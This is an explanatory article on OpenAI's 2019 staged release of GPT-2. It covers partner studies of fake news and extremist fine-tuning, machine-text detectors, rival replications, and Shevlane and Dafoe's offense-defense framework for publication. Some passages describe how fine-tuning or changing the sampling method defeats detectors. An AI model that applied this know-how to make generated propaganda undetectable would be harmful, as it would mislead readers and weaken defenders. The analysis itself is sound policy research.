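The case for Bostrom's influence is much weaker. Solaiman and colleagues cite none of his work among their 82 references, but this proves little because they don't cite the 2018 report either. The Charter does resemble his advice to share safety research freely and to grow more careful with science and code as AI advances, and seven of the 2018 report's authors worked at the institute he had founded. But Sutskever had expressed a similar idea in writing to his colleagues, and the danger OpenAI named in 2019 was misuse, which was never Bostrom's main concern. Bostrom's influence is therefore possible, but it is inferred only from similar ideas and personal connections. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework appeared in December 2019, a month after the last release, so it cannot have influenced the decision.

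### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained four versions of GPT-2, which differed mainly in their number of parameters. The larger versions generally wrote more coherent text. OpenAI wanted to learn from how each version was used before deciding whether to release the next.

| 2019 | Size of the model released | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The scientific paper and code for generating text |
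| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, a simple detector, and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a model contract for research partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

The paper and the early announcements put the three smaller sizes at 117, 345 and 762 million.

The plan was less settled in February than this timeline suggests. OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months, and at first it seemed that the largest model might never come out. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it released the second model. Solaiman and colleagues write that OpenAI adopted a staged process instead of a full release in February. That matches what happened, but in February OpenAI had not publicly committed to releasing the larger models.

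In the license for the February model, OpenAI asked users to behave responsibly and to label text generated by GPT-2. Shevlane knew of no attempt to enforce these terms, and an OpenAI employee conceded to him that the company couldn't enforce a license everywhere, for instance against authoritarian governments.

### What the research partners found

OpenAI gave four university groups early access to the larger models. Researchers at Cornell studied whether people believed articles written by GPT-2, and a center at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. A group at the University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and one at the University of Texas at Austin studied how detectable the output was after the model was retrained on a particular subject.

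In their first study, Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article from its first paragraph or two. Each size of the model wrote 20 continuations, and the researchers kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the samples from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66 percent of the time. The rate for the two larger models was around 75 percent, statistically similar to the rate for the real articles.

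The first study tested what a model can do when a person chooses its best work. Because a spammer would prefer not to read 20 drafts, Kreps and McCain ran a second study without any selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program then removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people recruited on a website for small paid tasks each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

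| Model | Average credibility (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The second model's stories were clearly more convincing than the first's, but the third model's improvement over the second was small enough to be chance. The largest model did get full marks slightly more often, from 19 of its 200 readers compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model.

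An average of 6.91 is about 3 out of 4 on each question, which is high for stories that nobody had checked. Many readers noticed errors or missing sources but still called the story credible because it sounded plausible. One reader complained that the story seemed to describe two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some readers suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author.

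These results helped OpenAI justify the November release, since the largest model seemed to add little to what people could already download, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. All the stories in the second study began with the same sentence, and Kreps and McCain surveyed readers for one model after another, so a change in who signed up could explain some of the difference between models. They also expected the gap between the two largest models to become statistically significant with more readers. And the study measured whether a story seemed credible, not whether it would change anyone's mind or vote.

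Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie at Middlebury studied whether extremists could use GPT-2 for their own purposes. They fine-tuned four copies of it, one each on white supremacist manifestos, Marxist-Leninist works, anarchist writing and speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. They then prompted each copy with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The copies soon picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and software that groups texts by topic could separate the four ideologies fairly cleanly. The white supremacist copy once mistakenly attacked Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos had recited such arguments to refute them. The researchers had not yet tested whether the output would convince anybody, though they planned to.

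### Telling machine text from human text

OpenAI also studied whether software could detect GPT-2's output, which depends heavily on how the model picks its words. Suppose that after "the cat sat on the" a model gives "mat" a 50 percent chance and "floor" 30 percent, while thousands of other words share the rest. With plain sampling, the model picks "mat" half of the time and occasionally picks something strange. With top-k sampling, it picks only from a fixed number of the most likely words, 40 in OpenAI's tests. The text reads more smoothly, but software can detect the absence of really unexpected words. With nucleus sampling, the model keeps the most likely words until their chances add up to a set total, such as 90 percent, so the number of candidates varies from word to word.

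Solaiman and colleagues report tests of three kinds of detector. The simplest compares how often words and pairs of words appear. Another uses GPT-2 itself, without further training, and flags a passage if GPT-2 assigns it a high probability. The strongest starts from RoBERTa, a language model built to analyze text, not write it, and is trained further on examples of human and machine writing. Half of the test passages were written by people, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

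| Detector | Text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 124-million model, plain sampling | 88% |
| Word counts | 1.5-billion model, plain sampling | 74% |
| Word counts | 124-million model, top-k sampling | 97% |
| Word counts | 1.5-billion model, top-k sampling | 93% |
| GPT-2 itself | Top-k sampling | 83–85% |
| GPT-2 itself | After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews | 76% |
| Further trained RoBERTa | 1.5-billion model | About 95% |

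Text from the larger models was harder to detect, and an attacker could make detection harder still by fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the model further on Amazon reviews without retraining the detector, accuracy fell to 76 percent. Changing the sampling method could also defeat a detector. RoBERTa detectors trained only on top-k text did hardly better than guessing on plain samples. A detector trained on nucleus samples from the smallest model caught 99 percent of that model's text but only 79 percent of the largest model's. Accuracy passed 90 percent only for passages of about 70 words or more, longer than many social media posts.

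When most posts are genuine, even a detector with 95 percent accuracy can flag more human posts than machine-written ones. If a forum gets 10,000 posts and machines wrote 100 of them, a detector that is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds will catch 95 and wrongly flag 495 posts by real people. A detector that misses nearly all machine-written text can be more useful if it almost never flags human writing. The Middlebury researchers found this pattern with Grover, a similar language model that could also serve as a detector. It caught very little of the extremist text they generated with fine-tuned models, but it recognized human writing almost perfectly. They argued that if it flagged even 1 or 2 percent of the posts from one network of accounts, investigators would have good reason to look closer.

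Unaided people were no better at spotting generated text. In one study that Solaiman and colleagues cite, paid online workers did about as well as chance, while students who had gone through several examples as a group did much better. Text generated with top-k sampling was the hardest for these readers to spot and the easiest for software, presumably because it lacks the strange words that people notice, and software can detect that lack. In another study, a program that highlighted unexpected words raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54 to 72 percent. OpenAI doubted that anyone could rely on the text alone and expected websites to make more use of other clues, such as how long a post took to write and how many accounts share an internet address.

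OpenAI released the RoBERTa detector in November and acknowledged that attackers could use it to practice evading detection.

### Looking for misuse

Solaiman and colleagues divided the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three groups by skill and resources. The least skilled act out of curiosity or ideology. People with moderate programming ability can build a harmful product, such as a tool for web spam. The most capable are well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as hackers who work for a government.

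OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organized hate campaigns. It found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but few had a definite plan, and those few showed little understanding of the technology. The discussions had died down by mid-May. Around the November release, OpenAI reported that people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it had seen no code or instructions for doing so. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

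OpenAI thought that press coverage of its own announcement had set off the early discussion. Bostrom had described this kind of risk eight years before as an attention hazard. OpenAI's warning that the model was dangerous drew the attention of would-be abusers, although few of them seem to have acted on it.

The lack of discussion on the forums is evidence about the two less skilled groups, because such people often plan in the open. If GPT-2 had given them an easy new way to do harm, somebody would probably have shared a tool for it. The forums are poor evidence about governments and sophisticated criminals, whom OpenAI acknowledged it couldn't observe. And if none of the 600 readers in Kreps and McCain's study suspected a machine, a propagandist who posted GPT-2 articles in 2019 might well have gone unnoticed.

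The timing further weakens the evidence. For most of the nine months, OpenAI had released only the smaller models, so its staff were watching for misuse of one model to decide whether to release a stronger one. They had about three months at each stage, and they noted that building such tools into a working operation is slow. Quiet forums also don't show that the delay prevented misuse, because we would expect the same quiet if GPT-2 had never been much use to criminals.

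Watching early users can still reveal unexpected uses. In 2021 OpenAI also used a staged release for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. OpenAI's staff had worried about surveillance, among other things. Outsiders discovered that they could use CLIP to guide image generators, which had not been one of OpenAI's main considerations. An employee told Shevlane that this changed how OpenAI thought about the model.

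### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. A warning about a powerful new ability easily sounds like a boast, because the ability is also an achievement. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had predicted missing words in Wikipedia articles slightly better than the previous best model, so now it was dangerous. Another wrote that the work was squarely within mainstream language research, and asked what OpenAI could achieve by withholding something that everyone else was building. Others resented that journalists had heard about the model before scientists did. Shevlane points out that academics already felt that company laboratories got too much credit for their papers.

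OpenAI did not claim to have invented a new method. Its staff thought the quality of the writing had improved greatly, which is compatible with a small gain on a standard test, since a slight improvement in prediction can turn gibberish into a readable article. The critics had a stronger case about publicity. Cameron admitted that OpenAI wanted to frame the discussion before Google started it, though that is a different motive from wanting to sell something.

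Critics also said that GPT-2 was too unreliable to help anyone do harm. It often contradicted itself, needed several attempts to produce a good passage, and was hard to keep on topic. The partners' studies partly answer this, because readers forgave many of the mistakes and Middlebury could steer the model with a modest collection of texts. But generating 20 articles to find three good ones may not take much less effort than writing three. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages from GPT-2 without close human supervision. On the evidence of 2019, the critics were mostly right about this model.

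OpenAI's better reply was that it was preparing for later models. It had said from the start that the staged release was an experiment and that it wasn't sure the decision was right. Cameron told Shevlane that if researchers waited until strong models arrived before changing how they published, they wouldn't be ready. This is a sensible reason to practice early, but GPT-2 did no visible harm, so researchers who thought OpenAI's first warning was exaggerated had some reason to discount the next one.

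Others thought the delay was pointless because anyone could copy the model. An assistant professor at New York University told a reporter that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. Shevlane puts the computing cost at roughly $25,000 to $50,000. Teams released comparable models before November, including OpenGPT-2 and CTRL, and Cameron acknowledged that this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the final version. By then OpenAI itself had written that it could not rely on secrecy, since it had already described the method and published the smaller versions.

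GPT-2 could sort, search and summarize text, which would be useful for surveillance. But withholding it for that reason would have achieved little, because other public models, such as Google's BERT, did those things about as well. So OpenAI concentrated on fake text, the one area where its model was clearly ahead, and the public discussion largely passed over the other uses.

Some of Shevlane's interviewees objected to the idea that researchers should manage the effects of their work. A senior researcher at a large company couldn't imagine a model that would do more harm than good, because he thought knowledge was beneficial on balance. A professor argued that any technology can hurt people, even a pen, and that its effects depend on the society that uses it. Several said that governments should deal with misuse, since researchers have no power to stop it. Shevlane thinks these arguments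 let researchers off too easily. In his view, calling a trained model knowledge hides the fact that researchers are handing out a machine that even its makers can hardly interpret. They also decide when and in what form society gets the machine, even if society decides how to use it.

In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and other organizations, held a dinner for researchers and managers. The guests disagreed about whether companies that already review papers before publication should also check them for malicious uses. One guest, who had recently designed a pre-publication review at a major laboratory, left wanting to look into adding this check.

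The most damaging complaint in practice was that OpenAI had shut out the people best able to study the model. A postdoctoral researcher told Shevlane that keeping a model private makes it harder to learn what it can do, good or bad, because people find that out by trying different things with it. A doctoral student at Berkeley agreed but noted, laughing, that by the time open release has shown that people can misuse a model, it is too late to take it back. An OpenAI employee replied that AI researchers could help detect machine text but had no idea how someone might use it to bring down a government in East Africa, and that the laboratory was consulting people who did.

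OpenAI meant its partnerships to address this complaint, but they were too small. Four groups received early access, while researchers from nearly 500 organizations had papers accepted at a single AI conference in 2020. The terms were also strict, according to a summary by Solaiman and colleagues. Partners had to report on their progress every four weeks and send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication, though only on safety grounds. Partners accepted unlimited liability, while OpenAI limited its own. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to negotiate each agreement separately, and suggested vetting researchers once for access to several models. It also warned that every additional partner made a leak more likely.

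OpenAI's own staff could not do enough research to make up the difference. Cameron recalled that in April 2019 a colleague alarmed him by pointing out that they did not have nearly enough research to make good decisions about the larger models. Rowan Zellers, who led the team behind Grover, said OpenAI had offered his group only a demonstration of one of the middle-sized models, without the weights or any way to change how it picked its words. They decided they couldn't do useful research with that and built their own model.

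## Teams that copied GPT-2 or released similar models

OpenAI's delay could hold off misuse only until somebody else released a model as good as the largest GPT-2. Several teams were able to do this, including Rowan Zellers's, which had decided to build its own model. OpenAI had described its method and published some of its code, the training text came from the public web, and anyone could rent the computing power. Four teams that reached GPT-2's full size in 2019 each had to decide whether to wait for OpenAI before releasing its model.

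### Why one team cannot wait alone

Suppose ten teams can each build a model whose release would do more harm than good. Each team judges the risk carefully and independently, with a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that release is safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one team publishes the model, after which everyone can copy it. With 50 teams, the chance of publication is about 92 percent.

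Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everybody. The three argued for a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone than their own judgment suggests.

The 40 percent figure assumes that the teams make their mistakes independently. Teams that read the same papers and talk to one another will often be right or wrong together, and if all ten always agreed, the chance would fall back to 5 percent. The example also assumes that release is harmful. If release would do good, each team's freedom to publish guards against the others being too cautious, which is roughly how OpenAI's critics saw GPT-2.

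Shevlane thinks AI researchers are badly placed to delay publication together. More than half of the papers at major conferences usually come from universities, which have little power to stop their staff from publishing. Researchers also need papers, and when someone warns that a model is dangerous, testing that claim is an obvious subject for one.

### Grover

In late May 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, announced Grover, a model they had started work on only in April. They wanted to study machine-written fake news before it became common, so they built the kind of tool they expected a propagandist to use. They trained it on 120 gigabytes of news articles, each with its headline, date, authors and website (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*). A user can type a headline such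 as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", choose a website, and get an article in that site's style, which makes Grover much easier to steer than GPT-2.

The largest Grover had 1.5 billion parameters, like the largest GPT-2. Training it cost about $25,000, and collecting the articles cost another $10,000. Paid readers found Grover's ordinary news less convincing than real news, but they trusted its propaganda more than propaganda written by people. On average, they rated articles from propaganda websites 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness and Grover's versions of the same stories 2.42.

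The team also turned Grover into a detector and compared it with existing ones. They trained each detector on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, then tested it on new articles. The paper's summary gives an accuracy of 92 percent for Grover and 73 percent for the best existing detectors, but in the detailed results the best rival reached only 70 percent.

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy on the largest Grover's articles |
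|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% |
| FastText, which counts words and phrases | 11 million | 63.8% |

Zellers and colleagues concluded that the best models for generating fake news are also the best at detecting it. But much of Grover's advantage came from its size, since the biggest Grover was more than four times as large as any rival. Between models of about the same size, Grover led by nine points.

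The team attributes the rest to a trace left by nucleus sampling. With the cutoff set at 96 percent, about 4 percent of the words people write fall outside the set the generator can choose from. The chance that a person writes 100 words without using one of these is about 2 percent (0.96^100), so a long passage with none probably came from a machine. A detector can use this clue only if it draws the line between likely and unlikely words where the generator does, and another copy of Grover draws it in nearly the same place.

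The team argued from this result that developers should release their generators, because otherwise defenders could do little against people who built their own. Zellers told Shevlane, "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it."

OpenAI's results weaken this argument. Its strongest detector, which was about 95 percent accurate, was built from RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, so a good detector need not be a generator. The two teams tested their detectors on different text, so the results don't show that RoBERTa is better than Grover. Solaiman and colleagues trained their detector on samples of GPT-2's writing, and a developer can publish samples without releasing the weights, as OpenAI had done in May.

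Defenders who have the weights can fine-tune the model as an attacker would and practice on the results, which they can't do with samples alone. But having the generator doesn't guarantee a good detector. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) describes a study by Adelani and colleagues in which people could use GPT-2 to write fake shopping reviews, and neither GPT-2 nor Grover could detect the reviews accurately.

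The Grover team's own release was a compromise. In May it published its training code, the smaller generators, and detectors of every size. Researchers could get the larger generators by emailing Zellers, who looked up their names online before replying. He told Shevlane that he wasn't worried about the model, but that some colleagues thought it was dangerous and he didn't want to "rub people the wrong way". In September the team made the largest generator public, reasoning that other large models were already available.

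### Leahy's replica

On 6 June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. In a technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. He had never worked with this type of model before. Google lent him the main computers for free through a program for researchers, and he told Shevlane that the computing was worth around $43,000.

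Leahy had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. OpenAI's warning was meant to slow the spread of models like GPT-2, but it also made building one more attractive to him, because it was "much cooler to do something scary".

OpenAI responded quickly and politely. Jack Clark, who led its policy team, and some of GPT-2's creators talked to Leahy, and Clark described how Russia had used disinformation on social media when it annexed Crimea. Leahy took the risk more seriously afterward but still meant to publish. Then he spoke to a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. The researcher thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but he argued that researchers would someday build much more dangerous systems and should already be getting used to respecting one another's caution. Leahy immediately decided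 not to publish, because he did not want to be remembered as the first person to break that norm.

His model was far weaker than he had thought. In *Addendum*, a follow-up post, he explained that he had made beginner's mistakes in testing it. On one standard test of word prediction, where a lower score is better, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and his copy 43.79. He doubted that his copy was as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anybody could already download. He withheld it anyway, because someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model and because publishing it would undercut his message.

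Leahy's decision not to release his model therefore withheld very little, but it shows that argument can lessen the unilateralist's curse. Persuasion worked here because he announced his plan weeks ahead and asked people to talk him out of it. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he later co-founded EleutherAI, the collective that developed the fully open GPT-J, and has since warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

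### OpenGPT-2

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published OpenGPT-2, their copy of GPT-2, on 22 August 2019, two days after OpenAI released the second-largest version. According to Shevlane, this was the first time that anyone could easily download a model roughly as good as the largest GPT-2. On most tests, OpenGPT-2 scored slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 but better than the version OpenAI had just released.

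Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimate in *OpenGPT-2* that the cost of training was about $50,000, and Google again provided the computing. The students had no experience with language models and started from Grover's code. The Grover team had withheld its largest generator in May, but its published training code made this copy much easier to produce.

The two students who copied GPT-2 gave two reasons for releasing their weights. First, OpenAI's strategy assumed that GPT-2 was hard to copy, and if two students could do it, so could many other people. Second, they accepted Zellers's argument that large models were the best defense against machine-written text. They had sent technical questions to GPT-2's creators and received no answer, but they never told OpenAI's policy team about their plans.

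AVID (2023), a public database of weaknesses in AI systems, lists Gokaslan and Cohen's copy of GPT-2 as proof that an attacker with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. That is true, but getting the computing power was a real obstacle. Gokaslan and Cohen used about $500,000 worth on ten versions, the first of which was the best, and got access only after finding someone at Brown who knew the head of Google's program. Gokaslan thought a patient person could make a copy for less than $10,000.

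He also thought Google was so generous because GPT-2 was easiest to train on Google's own chips, and each new project advertised them. He said Google asked the students to publish quietly because Leahy had attracted too much attention. All four teams trained their models on Google's machines, so OpenAI needed cooperation from Google as well as from other researchers. Google sold computing, which gave it a commercial reason to help people build large models.

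### CTRL

In September 2019 the business software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, slightly larger than GPT-2. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (*CTRL*, 2019) trained it on 140 gigabytes of text for about two weeks. They don't give a cost, but they used the same number of Google's chips as the Grover team for the same length of time, so training would have cost about $25,000 at the prices the Grover team paid.

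CTRL was trained on text labeled by source, and users can type these labels to control what the model writes. For example, they can ask for a one-star product review or a post in the style of Reddit's conspiracy theory forum. The critics' objection that GPT-2 was too hard to control was weaker for CTRL and Grover, so comparing the models only by size would understate the risk of releasing these two.

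Salesforce published everything at once. Keskar and colleagues appealed to openness and replication as scientific principles, and added that scientists' voluntary bans had failed to control technologies with many uses. As precautions, the company had experts at the Partnership on AI review the release in advance, and its researchers tried to imagine how people might misuse the model. They also published a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force, and asked users to email them about how they were using the model. They did not contact OpenAI's policy team.

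Those precautions might reveal a harmful use, but Salesforce could not have stopped it because users already had the weights. The history of failed bans is also a weak argument against waiting two more months, because OpenAI had asked for a delay, which needs much less cooperation than a permanent ban.

### What the delay bought

Shevlane estimates that a malicious person could first have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2 about four to seven months after February 2019. OpenAI took almost nine months to release its own. Other teams therefore shortened the delay, but it still had some value.

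Withholding GPT-2's weights mattered most for people who could run a model but not train one. OpenAI's monitoring suggested that these people had few serious plans for GPT-2, so delaying them probably prevented little harm. A government or a well-funded criminal group could have built a similar model by the spring, since the Grover team took about two months and spent around $35,000. OpenAI could not observe these groups, and withholding the weights hardly slowed them.

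The delay gave defenders some time to build detectors, but it also made the largest models harder to study. Until August, most outside researchers could study them only if they were among OpenAI's four partners or wrote to Zellers for Grover. His checks on applicants were weak. Still, his approach let far more researchers work on defenses while keeping the largest generator off public websites for another few months.

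OpenAI also hoped to encourage a habit of caution, and it had more success with companies than with universities. Hugging Face announced in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 also followed OpenAI's schedule, although it thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and did not release the weights. But it published the training code, and Gokaslan thought that a high school student with enough money could use it to build a similar model.

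Shevlane thinks companies found it easier to wait because they review papers before publication and employ people who worry about the public reaction. Some of this evidence is secondhand. He could not interview the researchers behind several of these decisions, and an OpenAI employee told him that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity. Companies may also prefer to keep a valuable model for themselves.

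The claim that copying makes withholding pointless holds for well-funded attackers and for the last stage of OpenAI's release plan. By November anyone could download CTRL, OpenGPT-2 or the largest Grover, so withholding the largest GPT-2 no longer protected anybody. Although others had released larger models, OpenAI said it kept to its schedule to show the community a complete staged release.

The claim that others could copy GPT-2 is a weaker reason for any one team to publish, because teams that act on it help make it true. The Brown students made this claim and published their copy, and the Grover team then cited the public models when it released its own. If every team reasons this way, no delay in release can last. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe later advised researchers to set aside what their colleagues are likely to publish.

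Cheaper computing shortens even a delay that everyone respects. Willison (2024), in *28th May 2024*, reported that a programmer could train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20. Clark looked back on the GPT-2 decision that year, and Willison (2024), in *3rd June 2024*, quoted him comparing AI risks to financial markets, where a trader can be right about what will happen and still lose money by getting the timing wrong.

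## The 2020 framework for judging whether publication helps attackers or defenders

In 2019 both sides of the argument over GPT-2 borrowed from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Gokaslan replied that several months seemed too long, since security researchers often keep a flaw quiet for only about a month. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI by arguing that language models weren't dangerous. When his own team released CTRL, he said that they were dangerous, and that this was a reason to publish because defenders needed the tools to study them.

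Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether ideas about disclosing software flaws also apply to AI. They listed the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more, and used them to compare several fields. They tentatively concluded that openness protects people less in AI than in computer security, and that publishing will make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

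### What the framework covers

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing research that people could use to do harm increases or reduces that harm. They call this the offense-defense balance of the published knowledge.

Shevlane and Dafoe set aside accidents, in which somebody uses a technology carelessly or the technology is faulty. In an appendix, they suggest that much of the framework would still apply to accidents, with careless users in place of attackers, but that the remedy would often be different. For example, developers can fix a text generator's tendency to produce racist remarks before releasing it, but they can't fix the people who would use a good generator for fraud. The framework also leaves out structural harms, such as unemployment or military instability, which can happen without anyone intending them.

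The framework also does not count the general benefits of science, such as economic growth and public oversight of research. Publishing research can therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worthwhile. For example, a cheap method for translating speech might help scammers more than banks, but its value to everyone else could easily outweigh the extra fraud.

The framework also doesn't cover Bostrom's main worries. Shevlane and Dafoe cite his 2017 paper only for the point that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on. They want norms that will still work for much stronger AI, but they don't discuss human extinction or whether publishing would lead to a closer race between developers.

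### Two earlier models

In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to reconcile the computer security slogan "there is no security through obscurity" with the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships." According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire sorted cases into four types by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
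|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source software |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing |

Swire thought computer security differs from military security mainly because attackers can try again. An army that crosses a hidden minefield suffers heavy losses in learning where the mines are. A hacker can buy a copy of a popular program and attack it thousands of times while losing almost nothing, so he will probably find the flaws whether or not anyone announces them.

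Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected on a mailing list that Swire had still made physical and computer security look too similar. People notice when somebody steals a chair, but they may never notice when somebody copies their files. This objection matters for AI too, because defenders learn little from attacks they don't detect, and a reader who believes a machine-written article has no reason to report it.

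Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, studied when a government should publish information that might help terrorists. One of their examples is the American program that checks visitors' fingerprints at the border. Two researchers used public data on fingerprint readers to show that a known terrorist could get through by making his prints harder to read. They also found that scanning more fingers when the prints were poor would fix the problem, even against terrorists who knew how the system worked. Secrecy about the readers would have kept the weakness from terrorists for a while, but it would also have prevented this analysis.

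A simplified calculation shows how their reasoning works for a weak point that the government already knows about. Let k be the chance that terrorists know about it too. An attack succeeds with probability a if the government keeps quiet, and with a lower probability b if publication leads to better protection. Publication also ensures that the terrorists know. If they attack whenever they know, the chance of a successful attack is k × a under secrecy and b after publication. The government should publish when

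b < k × a, which means k > b/a.

Suppose attacks now succeed 80 percent of the time. If publication would cut the success rate to 20 percent, the government should publish whenever it thinks the terrorists are more than 25 percent likely to know already. If publication would cut the rate only to 60 percent, the threshold rises to 75 percent. Shapiro and Siegel suggest judging what terrorists know by what they can easily see. Anyone can watch trains carry dangerous chemicals past the US Capitol, but terrorists would need to do serious research to learn that airport swabs miss a certain explosive.

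Their full model includes two complications that Shevlane and Dafoe later left out. First, protecting one target may send attackers to another that matters more. Second, fear of blame can make secrecy attractive to officials even when publication would be safer. In a survey of 186 homeland security officials, 53 percent thought a political backlash was very likely if someone attacked a weak point they had made public.

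### What publication does for attackers

The search-box flaw in the shops' software illustrates the factors. The researcher who found it is deciding whether to publish the string that reveals a shop's customer list.

She needs to know what thieves would have learned if she had kept quiet, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. A thief could discover the flaw himself by typing odd strings into the search boxes of many shops. The chance of this depends on thieves' skill and money. If thieves readily share what they find, one discovery may be enough for all of them. The more likely they are to get the string anyway, the less harm her publication does. The framework deliberately excludes the possibility that another researcher would publish it.

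She also needs to know whether thieves could use what she publishes, which is their absorption and application capacity. Several things affect it:

- **Receptiveness.** Many attackers don't read technical papers or wouldn't understand them. They may understand a short post with a demonstration.
- **Sufficiency.** The string is all that a thief needs. Somebody who reads a paper about growing a virus still needs a laboratory and practical skill.
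- **Transferability.** Attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge. A description of how a burglar alarm detects movement also tells a burglar how to avoid setting it off.

### What publication does for defenders

Counterfactual possession and the capacity to use knowledge matter for defenders as well. If the software company would soon have found the flaw itself, a public report helps it little. A warning is most useful when a system has many possible weaknesses and nobody knows where to look. If there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, its defenders have probably thought of it.

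Publication may also bring more people to work on a solution, but this helps only if a solution exists. Programmers can fix the search box by changing a few lines, but some weaknesses are part of a system's basic design. In other cases defenders can't remove the weakness but can detect attacks, and then it matters whether detection is enough to stop or deter them. Some attacks are so powerful that they would overwhelm any defense.

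A solution also has to reach the people at risk. A website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor at once, whereas fixing a flaw in a door lock requires thousands of people to act separately. People will accept a software update more readily than replace their locks or change how they deal with one another.

The greater the potential harm, the more damage or good publication can do. For example, publishing a flaw in Facebook can do more of either than publishing a flaw in a small website.

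Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to compare several ways of publishing. A team could release only its main findings, add the code or the trained model, or share some material only with other scientists. It could also work more on defensive tools and release those first. Withholding code makes a method harder for unskilled attackers to use, but others often build on the paper and make it easy again.

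### The Goldilocks zone

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. An attacker's gain is roughly his chance of using the knowledge if it is published minus his chance of using it if it isn't. In an invented example, publication might raise an amateur's chance from 0 to 5 percent, a criminal business's from 10 to 80 percent, and a state's from 90 to 100 percent. The gains are 5, 70 and 10 percentage points, so the business is in the zone.

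The edges of the zone depend on what researchers publish. If only a few of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even very capable attackers gain from reading about it, so the zone extends upward. If researchers publish a finished attack program that anyone can run, the zone extends downward to people with almost no skill.

An AI release can contain several kinds of knowledge, each of which matters to different groups. The scientific insight matters most to strong groups that could nearly have found it themselves. Code matters more to weaker groups, since strong ones can write their own after reading the paper. Weights matter most to people who can't afford to train a model, a group that grows as training costs rise.

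### How other fields compare

Software flaws are a favorable case for openness. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a flaw without help. In the calculation based on Shapiro and Siegel's work, k is high and b is close to zero, so publishing after a short delay makes sense.

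Biologists face a harder choice. Publication may help if researchers can develop a treatment for a virus within a reasonable time. But some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and there is still no vaccine for HIV. Publishing how to make such a virus would do little to help defenders.

In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a method for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He said the only simple and complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant giving up something useful and changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because he had applied the habits of computer security, where flaws can be patched quickly, to a field where they can't.

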